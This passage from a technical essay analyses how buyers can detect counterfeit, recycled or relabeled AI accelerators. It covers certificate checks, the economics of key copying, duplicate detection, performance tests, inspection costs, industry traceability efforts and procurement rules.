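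A much simpler test for a buyer who has the accelerator is to put it in their own server, disconnect the server from the network, and send the challenge. A fake card would then need a hidden radio to reach a genuine device, and a metal enclosure would block its signal. The buyer can carry the signed report to another computer to check for revocation. But if the buyer runs the test on a networked server that the seller set up, that server's software could forward the challenge to a genuine device without any special hardware in the card.

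Knowing which key to expect also helps. If the maker sends the buyer a list of the device certificates in an order, a borrowed device's certificate won't be on it unless the counterfeiter obtained one of the listed devices. The list has to come from the maker or another trusted source, since a dishonest seller would list the borrowed device.

### When copying a key pays

Suppose it costs *C* to extract a key, the counterfeiter sells *n* fakes with that key before the maker revokes it, and each fake earns a profit *p* before the cost of the key. Copying pays when

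*C* ÷ *n* < *p*.

If extraction costs $20,000 and each fake earns $4,000, the counterfeiter needs to sell more than five fakes per key. The numbers below are invented, but they show how much depends on *n*:

| Situation | Fakes sold per key | Key cost per fake | Total profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole model shares a key, and the maker hesitates to revoke it | 1,000 | $20 | $3,980,000 |
| Each device has its own key, but nobody compares certificates | 40 | $500 | $140,000 |
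| Each device has its own key, and the maker quickly spots copies | 3 | $6,667 | −$8,000 |

A shared key makes *n* large for two reasons. Thousands of genuine devices have the same key, so another device with that key doesn't look suspicious. Revoking the key also hurts all their owners, which gives the maker a reason to wait. Cable operators have faced this choice with modem manufacturers' certificates. Excentis' *Revoked EuroDOCSIS Manufacturer Certificates* warns that rejecting a revoked certificate also cuts off legitimate customers. It advises operators with such customers to ask the supplier for an upgrade and watch for duplicates in the meantime.

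With one key per device, a second device with the same key is suspicious, and revoking the key affects at most one honest owner.

Better protection inside the chip raises *C*. A key in the main die forces the counterfeiter to attack an advanced processor instead of a small security chip. That doesn't make the key safe by itself, since the Intel keys also belonged to the main processor. A PUF can raise *C* further, but if an attacker captures the PUF-derived key while it's in use, a fake can store it in ordinary memory. Neither defense limits how many fakes can use a key once it has been extracted.

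The October 2025 figure shows how low *C* can be. At $1,000 per key, a counterfeiter earning $4,000 per fake could put a different key in each one, avoiding duplicates, and still make money. The cost per key could be even lower because the equipment is reusable. But the counterfeiter would also need access to a genuine device for each fake. If that meant buying and destroying a $25,000 accelerator, its price would be part of *C* and the fraud would lose money. A dishonest repair shop that could copy keys from its customers' devices wouldn't have this expense.

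There doesn't seem to be a public figure for the cost of extracting an H100's fused key, so a buyer can't yet use the model to judge whether copying one would be profitable.

Revocation limits *n* only if the maker acts before the counterfeiter has sold many fakes. It does less to protect people who have already bought a fake. A fake accelerator only has to pass the check on the day of delivery. If the maker revokes its certificate a month later, the seller may already have the money.

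### Finding one certificate in two places

Cable companies learned from cloned modems, which let people use the network without paying, how hard duplicates are to find. Cablefax (2005) reported that someone with $40 of software and equipment and 15 minutes' access to a modem could copy everything inside it. The clone might run for weeks or months on a different part of the network before anyone noticed.

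Cisco (2007) describes a feature that checks for two modems with the same address on one piece of network equipment. A clone connected to other equipment would escape that check. CircleID (2016) recommends a central record for the whole network, which can catch a clone even if someone has also copied the certificate.

A company with a large fleet of accelerators has a similar advantage over a single buyer. Suppose a counterfeiter puts one key in 20 fakes and sells them at random. If a company buys a fraction *s* of everything on the market, the chance that it gets at least two of the 20 is

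1 − (1 − *s*)²⁰ − 20 × *s* × (1 − *s*)¹⁹.

This chance is about 61% for a company that buys 10% of the market, about 0.02% for one that buys 0.1%, and zero for someone who buys a single accelerator. A company doesn't need the maker's help, because it can sort its own list of certificates.

A careful counterfeiter would avoid selling two copies to the same customer, so only someone who sees many customers' checks could find the duplicate. The maker is in the best position to do this. NVIDIA's revocation server, for example, could flag a certificate that customers in Texas and Singapore both check on the same afternoon. The maker would have to log the queries, and that log would have the same privacy and coverage problems as a registry.

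Two sightings of the same key don't prove fraud, because owners move and sell accelerators. A fleet owner can find out by challenging both devices at once. If both answer correctly, either both hold the key or one is relaying its challenges to the other. Switching one off and challenging the other again can help distinguish these cases, because a fake that relays challenges stops answering when it can't reach the genuine device.

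If both devices have the key, the certificate can't show which is the original, and the honest owner may be penalized. Nintendo Life (2025) reports that a buyer of secondhand Switch games said Nintendo had banned their console from online services. A previous owner had apparently copied a cartridge, so Nintendo saw its unique key on more than one console. Nintendo lifted the ban after the buyer sent photographs of the cartridges and proof of purchase. Tom's Hardware describes another buyer with the same problem. An accelerator maker that automatically revoked every duplicated certificate would need a similar appeal process and some inspection to identify the original.

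Large owners can also keep a signed list of the processors they control. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* reports that Intel has published a way for an operator to endorse specific processors, although the tools weren't yet available when the essay appeared. Resetting a processor gives it a new identifier, so reports forged under the old one no longer match the current endorsement. Endorsement protects a fleet after installation, but an operator could also endorse a processor that was fake on arrival.

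### Response-time limits and performance tests

Forwarding a challenge takes time, so a buyer could reject answers that arrive too late. But signing takes much longer than the signal's journey, and the signing time varies. Suppose a chip needs a millisecond to sign and genuine chips differ by 1%, or 10 microseconds. A signal in optical fiber travels about 2 kilometers in 10 microseconds, so a genuine device up to a kilometer away could answer within the normal range. Repeating the test averages out random variation but not the differences between chips.

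*On the Root of Trust Identification Problem* (2020) reports that signing times vary far too much for distance-measuring protocols, which tolerate errors of only several nanoseconds. These protocols also need special radios and precise clocks wired to the part that holds the key, and ordinary devices don't have that hardware. A looser limit on response time is still useful against distant relays, because a genuine device 5,000 kilometers away adds at least 50 milliseconds to every answer. It doesn't help against a device in the next rack, which adds almost no delay.

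A time limit does nothing against a copied key or a moved security chip, because the answer comes from inside the fake. A performance test can help in all three cases, since it measures the hardware that does the computing. For example, a gaming card with a copied H100 key can't fill 80 gigabytes of memory if it has only 24.

A fake could try to forward the work too, so the buyer should test with more data than a network can carry quickly. A fast expansion slot moves about 64 gigabytes per second, and a 100-gigabit network connection moves 12.5. Sending 80 gigabytes of fresh random data would take about 1.3 seconds through the slot and 6.4 over the network. The test must also require the real chip's computing power. Otherwise, a fake with a slower chip could do the work itself in time and get only the signature from the genuine chip.

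*Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) uses a GPU's memory timing as a fingerprint. The method needs no key from the maker and works on consumer cards, which have no certificate to check. However, a buyer would need a trusted measurement of the original GPU for comparison.

Performance tests are weakest when the fake contains real silicon from the same family. NVIDIA's CMP 170HX, a cryptocurrency mining card, has the same type of die as the A100 but with much of it switched off. TechRadar's *Voltage glitch unlocks 80GB on Nvidia's CMP 170HX* describes how a researcher named Kate wrote to fuses that NVIDIA had locked. She raised the usable memory from 8 gigabytes to as much as 80 and enabled 120 to 126 processor units, compared with 108 in a retail A100. Writing fuses is different from reading a secret key, so this doesn't show that anyone can copy a GPU's identity.

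It does show that a cheap card can pass many of the tests a buyer might use to recognize an A100. A card with all its units enabled could be recognized as fake by the extra ones, but a counterfeiter could presumably enable only 108. A buyer would do better to test features such as NVLink, the fast connection between GPUs, which Kate's work left untested or incomplete.

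## Certificates and inspection together on one delivery

Each check described so far misses at least one kind of fraud, so a careful buyer has to combine them. The table assumes the maker offers a full certificate check. "Outside records" are records kept by someone other than the seller, such as the maker's shipping list. Records the buyer reads from a running accelerator count as electrical tests.

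| Fraud | Certificate check | Visual and physical inspection | Electrical test | Outside records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clone | Found: no certified key | Often found, unless the copy is careful | Found if slow or faulty | Found if the serial number is invented |
| Overproduced chip | Found if the maker controls signing | Missed: same silicon | Missed: works normally | Found if the maker compares counts |
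| Reject | Found if the maker signs after the final test | Mostly missed: genuine markings | Found if the test covers the fault | Found if the plant logged the failure |
| Remarked chip | Found if the certificate includes the false detail | Often found: sanding, new print | False model found, false grade often missed | Found if the maker looks up the chip |
| Recycled chip | Missed: the key still works | Sometimes found: solder, worn contacts | Sometimes found: usage records | Found if the first owner reported it |
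| Moved die | Missed: the key moves too | Sometimes found: solder traces | Sometimes found: wrong speed or memory | Found if a record pairs die and board |
| Moved or copied key | Missed: the signature is genuine | Moved chip sometimes found, copied key missed | Found if the hardware is too weak | Found if someone spots a duplicate |

The certificate check works well in the top four rows and poorly in the bottom three, where the seller is lying about something that happened after the maker signed the certificate. Electrical tests are most useful for rejects. ACT's *AS6171 Comparison to AS6081*, a test laboratory's guide from 2017, notes that rejects have the maker's own markings and may seem fine until they fail an electrical test.

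The last column looks the strongest, but every cell in it depends on someone having kept the record and being willing to share it.

### A delivery of 1,000 accelerators

Suppose a company buys 1,000 accelerators that a broker sells as new, but 14 are recycled and 6 are clones or older models with new labels. These numbers and the success rates below are illustrative.

A 2% share of bad units is at least plausible. The consultancy DfR's *Counterfeit Detection Strategies* (2012) puts the probability of a counterfeit at 0.02% for parts from the maker, 0.2% from a licensed distributor, 2% from a known broker and 20% from an unknown one. Each figure is ten times the one before, so they are probably a rule of thumb.

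The company first runs a certificate check on every unit. If the check is perfect, all six clones and relabeled units fail, and the company removes them. That leaves 14 bad units in 994:

14 ÷ 994 ≈ 1.4%.

The company has checked 1,000 signatures and lowered the share of bad units from 2% to 1.4%.

While each accelerator is still in the server, the company also reads its total running time. Suppose the seller reset this record on four of the 14 used units. The records on the other ten show thousands of hours, so the company removes those units too, leaving 4 bad units in 984, or 0.4%.

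Finally, a laboratory inspects a random sample of 50 without opening any packages. Suppose it recognizes half of the used units it examines. Each of the remaining four then has a 50 ÷ 984 × 0.5 ≈ 2.5% chance of being both in the sample and recognized. The chance of finding at least one is

1 − (1 − 0.025)⁴ ≈ 10%.

So nine times out of ten the laboratory finds nothing, and all four go into service.

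Inspection alone would have done little better. Suppose the laboratory also recognizes 80% of the clones and relabeled units it examines. With all 20 bad units still in the delivery, testing a sample of 50 has about a 45% chance of exposing at least one, but removes only 0.6 bad units on average.

| Checks | Bad units left, on average | Share of remaining units |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 2.0% |
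| Inspection of 50 units | 19.4 | 1.9% |
| Certificates on all units | 14 | 1.4% |
| Certificates and usage records on all units | 4 | 0.4% |
| All of these | 3.9 | 0.4% |

The table understates the value of finding even one bad unit, because its figures are for a company that discards the bad units it finds and keeps the rest. A sensible buyer who found six clones and relabeled units would stop trusting the broker and either reject the delivery or inspect all of it. The biggest benefit of the certificate check may therefore be its warning about the other 14 units. If the broker's only fraud were selling used accelerators as new, the check would give no warning, because all 1,000 signatures would be valid.

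The result also looks different in money. Suppose a new accelerator costs $25,000, a used one is worth $15,000, and the six clones and relabeled units are worth nothing. The 20 bad units then cost the company

6 × $25,000 + 14 × $10,000 = $290,000.

The certificate check finds fewer than a third of the bad units, but those units account for $150,000 of that loss, more than half. Units found through the usage records account for another $100,000, and the four units that pass every check cost the company $40,000.

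If the mix is reversed, so that 14 units are clones or relabeled and six are used, the certificate check leaves 6 bad units in 986, or 0.6%. If usage records expose the same proportion of used units as before, the share of bad units falls to about 0.2%. The chance that a sample of 50 exposes a bad unit rises only slightly, from 45% to 51%. The kind of fraud a buyer faces therefore affects the value of a certificate check much more than the value of a random sample, which depends mostly on sample size.

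For accelerators, the first mix is more realistic, since working clones are so hard to build.

The four units that passed everything have genuine keys, clean exteriors and reset records. The buyer might still catch them by checking the maker's shipping list. If it shows that NVIDIA, say, sold units with these four serial numbers to a cloud company in 2023, the buyer has good reason to ask why they are being sold as new in 2026. Units with moved dies could pass the same checks, and the shipping list might not reveal them, because the die's number might belong to a recent sale.

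### What the checks cost

Published inspection prices are old and apply to ordinary chips. NTS's *Counterfeit Component Testing, Inspection & Certification Programs*, a laboratory's undated sales page that cites a 2011 Senate hearing, gives $800 to $2,000 for a lot of fewer than 200 parts. The price depends on whether the laboratory can find the problem visually or has to destroy samples. The distributor AERI's *Counterfeit Parts* (2013) gives a price of more than $400 per lot for tests that include X-rays and opening the package. It adds that some manufacturers choose only the free tests, such as wiping the label with solvent, and that these aren't always the ones that need reliability least.

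Those fees are small compared with the price of an accelerator. Opening one $25,000 unit costs as much as a dozen of NTS's most expensive screenings.

Time varies more between tests. ACT lists solvent baths of up to 45 minutes at about 105 °C, and a laboratory can presumably treat several samples at once. If a full electrical test takes three hours, in line with the University of Florida slides, testing 1,000 accelerators on one station would take about four months of continuous operation.

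Most of the time in a certificate check goes into handling the cards. If a technician needs an hour to put eight accelerator cards in a server, run the check and take them out again, the whole delivery would take 125 hours, or about three working weeks. A company that was going to install the cards in its own servers anyway would need very little extra time.

| | Certificate check | Inspection and electrical tests |
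|---|---|---|
| Time per unit | Minutes, mostly handling | Minutes for a look at the outside, hours for a full electrical test |
| Equipment | A suitable server, which for an H100 means one with confidential computing | Microscopes, X-ray and acoustic equipment, a tester for each type of chip |
| Units destroyed | None | Every unit the laboratory opens |
| Main cause of false alarms | Setup errors | Misread marks and normal variation |
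| Help needed from the maker | Certificates, revocation and firmware services | Often none, but sometimes a test program |

False alarms are easier to resolve with certificates than with inspection. Suppose 1% of the genuine accelerators fail the first certificate check because of old firmware. The company would see about ten false alarms along with the six real alarms, and most of the ten would pass after an update. If the laboratory wrongly flags 10% of the genuine units it inspects, a sample of 50 would produce about five false alarms and an average of 0.6 real ones. Resolving each of these may require comparing the flagged unit with a genuine one, or opening it.

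Auburn University's *CVAT*, a web tool that grew out of US Army-funded research, automatically searches for the best set of AS6171 inspection tests within a buyer's budget. It uses expert ratings and results from several laboratories. The AS6171 methods don't include a certificate check, so a buyer has to weigh that option separately.

The biggest hidden drawback of the certificate check may be that it depends on the maker. Physical inspection doesn't, so a laboratory can inspect a 20-year-old chip from a company that no longer exists. If a maker shut down its revocation service for an old accelerator, a buyer with a saved root certificate could still verify signatures but wouldn't find out about stolen keys. Makers have a strong reason to run these services for customers who buy new equipment, but much less reason to keep them running for people who buy it secondhand ten years later.

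### How far the industry has got

Data centers are ahead of everyone else because their newer GPUs, network processors and security blocks often have certified keys, and data center owners have the staff to check those keys. In *Chip Traceability Viewpoint*, a Google and Microsoft talk at a NIST workshop, Andersen, Eilertson and colleagues (2026) say that cloud providers must verify that their hardware is authentic but can't do it alone.

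Lee Harrison of Siemens EDA, which makes chip design software, told Semiconductor Engineering that large data-center operators also want to pay for trusted chips because of silent data corruption, in which a faulty chip produces wrong answers without reporting an error. An operator that finds such a chip wants to know which factory and batch it came from. This demand may spread device identity faster than concern about counterfeits does, because every operator with enough chips eventually has some faulty ones.

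Semiconductor Engineering calls the use of digital certificates for chips "spotty, at best". Small and analog parts are the hardest to cover. Semiconductor Engineering's *Untrusted Analog Components Add Risks For Critical Infrastructure* explains that built-in identities are too expensive for many small devices, and that some sensors are made with processes that can't put memory on the die. A chip also needs power to respond with its key, so a factory can't use the key to check a loose part on a tray. Several companies are instead developing marks that a camera can read, including diamond dust in a thin film and random patterns of reflective particles in ink.

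Accelerator boards have this gap too. Their voltage regulators and capacitors have no keys, so a buyer who has verified the GPU still doesn't know whether the parts that supply its power are genuine.

SEMI, the chip industry association behind the E142 record format, is trying to connect the separate systems. In September 2025 it published T26, a standard for tracing parts through a shared ledger (SEMI, 2025). It has also started an early-stage project called Phase 0. SEMI's chief technology officer, Grupen-Shemansky (2026), presented it at the same NIST workshop in *SEMI Phase 0 Traceability Project*. She told Semiconductor Engineering that the first task was to agree on what traceability should achieve and find the gaps in the current structure. In another of the magazine's articles, she said that nobody had yet developed a system for following a chip from design to end of life under one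 global ID.

Lightman, Amberiadis and Rekhi (2026) report in *Semiconductor Supply Chain & Traceability Effort at NIST* that few companies at the workshop wanted to give up their internal systems for a universal one. Participants were willing to adopt shared terms and ways to exchange data, but had no consensus on who should pay. A group of cloud companies and chipmakers aimed to agree on a minimum set of data within six months, then test it and estimate the added cost over the following six. As of May 2026, NIST planned to start on a prototype within a couple of months and probably hold a workshop on its progress in spring 2027.

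While thin margins hold back the assembly plants, chip designers worry more about secrecy. *Comments of the Semiconductor Industry Association* (2025), the US industry's response to a NIST draft on traceability, says that a chipmaker's customer may also be its competitor. If the chipmaker had to reveal which outside firms worked on a design, the customer could hire away the engineers and build a replacement. Someone who could send bulk queries to a traceability system might also work out a company's sales volume, suppliers and customers. SIA wants a voluntary system that stores only links, while each company keeps its own data and decides who can see it.

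The secrecy objection is reasonable, but it applies much more to shared records than to device certificates. A certificate that contains a public key and a model name reveals almost nothing about a maker's suppliers. Makers can therefore adopt the certificate check, which found six bad units in the example, without settling this argument. Companies are reluctant to share the records that could expose the other 14.

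### What purchasing rules require

US defense contractors follow the Defense Federal Acquisition Regulation Supplement (DFARS). Under its *Sources of Electronic Parts* (2023), they must first try to buy from the original maker, its authorized suppliers, or companies that buy only from those two. If a part is out of production and none of these sources has it in stock, contractors may use other suppliers they have approved, but they take responsibility for the part's authenticity. A contractor that has to buy from any other source, or can't confirm that a part is unused, must notify the government and have the part inspected, tested and authenticated.

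A second clause, DFARS's *Contractor Counterfeit Electronic Part Detection and Avoidance System* (2023), applies to contractors under federal cost accounting standards and to their subcontractors. Its definition of a counterfeit includes used parts sold as new and parts with false grades, serial numbers or date codes. Circuit assemblies count as parts, so the clause covers accelerator cards. Contractors must choose tests according to the probability of receiving a counterfeit, the probability that the test will detect it, and the harm it could cause. They must report suspect parts and can't return them to the seller until the parts are shown to be authentic, which prevents the seller from reselling them.

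Neither clause mentions device certificates. A contractor could probably use a certificate check as part of "authentication", but not to confirm that an accelerator is unused. Intel presents its signed platform certificates and component lists as a way to help meet DFARS. They may well help trace parts, but the contractor still has to meet the other rules. The Pentagon rewrote this part of its rulebook in 2026 and kept the counterfeit policy, as DoD's *Class Deviation—Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 46* shows.

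A separate proposal, the FAR Council's *Federal Acquisition Regulation Prohibition on Certain Semiconductor Products and Services* (2026), would partially implement a law that, from December 23, 2027, bars federal agencies from buying products containing certain semiconductors. The ban concerns where chips come from, so it can apply to authentic chips.

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, most of which applies from December 11, 2027, sets security rules for digital products. Manufacturers must take due care that parts from other companies don't compromise a product's security, and each product must have a type, batch or serial number or some other identification. The act doesn't require a device key or a test for used parts. Daniel DiMase of the consultancy Aerocyonics told Semiconductor Engineering that the act is one of several laws that suggest traceability will no longer be optional. Regulation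 may be heading that way, but the act itself requires much less.

### Whether certificates will replace inspection

Some people in the industry expect device identity to make most other checks unnecessary. Harrison told Semiconductor Engineering that with proper records of a chip's origin, you can guarantee where it was made, and concluded, "Therefore, it can't be counterfeited." Supply & Demand Chain Executive's *Securing Global Supply Chains From the Chip Up* argues for securing the chip itself in place of "after-the-fact controls".

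Stremlau makes a more moderate case in *From Compliance Checklists to Cryptographic Evidence*, a 2026 conference talk for the Trusted Computing Group. Stremlau argues that audits and periodic inspections are hard to scale and show a product's state at only one moment, but presents cryptographic evidence as a complement to existing checks. Das's conference preview lists the talk under NVIDIA, which sells equipment with cryptographic device identities.

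SIA is more skeptical, warning that tracing chips can't by itself reliably detect tampering, especially by skilled and well-funded attackers. It doesn't expect inspection to catch the tampering that tracing misses, because comparing products with a trusted reference takes too much time and money for broad use.

Even people who work on physical and electrical tests mostly accept that criticism. Williams and colleagues call physical testing impractical for large batches because it usually involves manual work and expensive equipment. Nguyen, in *Predict the Risk. Prove the Part. A Unified Counterfeit Mitigation Strategy*, says traditional inspection can be slow and still give low confidence, and proposes more systematic comparison with verified samples. *Out-of-Band Power Side-Channel Detection for Semiconductor Supply Chain Integrity at Scale* (2026) looks for an electrical method that could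 screen chips in volume without the cost of detailed imaging.

Harrison's claim is close to right if "counterfeit" means a chip from the wrong maker. It is wrong under the DFARS definition, which includes the 14 used accelerators in the example even though they all came from the right factory. Certificates will probably replace most inspection for clones among new data-center parts. They can't replace inspection for older chips that have no keys, or in a secondhand market where the main fraud is lying about a chip's past use.

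But they could make inspection much more efficient there. Suppose the maker gives the company in the example a production date for each certified ID, and the four used accelerators that passed every other check are among the 50 oldest in the delivery. If the laboratory inspects those 50 instead of a random 50, its chance of recognizing at least one rises from 10% to 1 − 0.5⁴, or about 94%.
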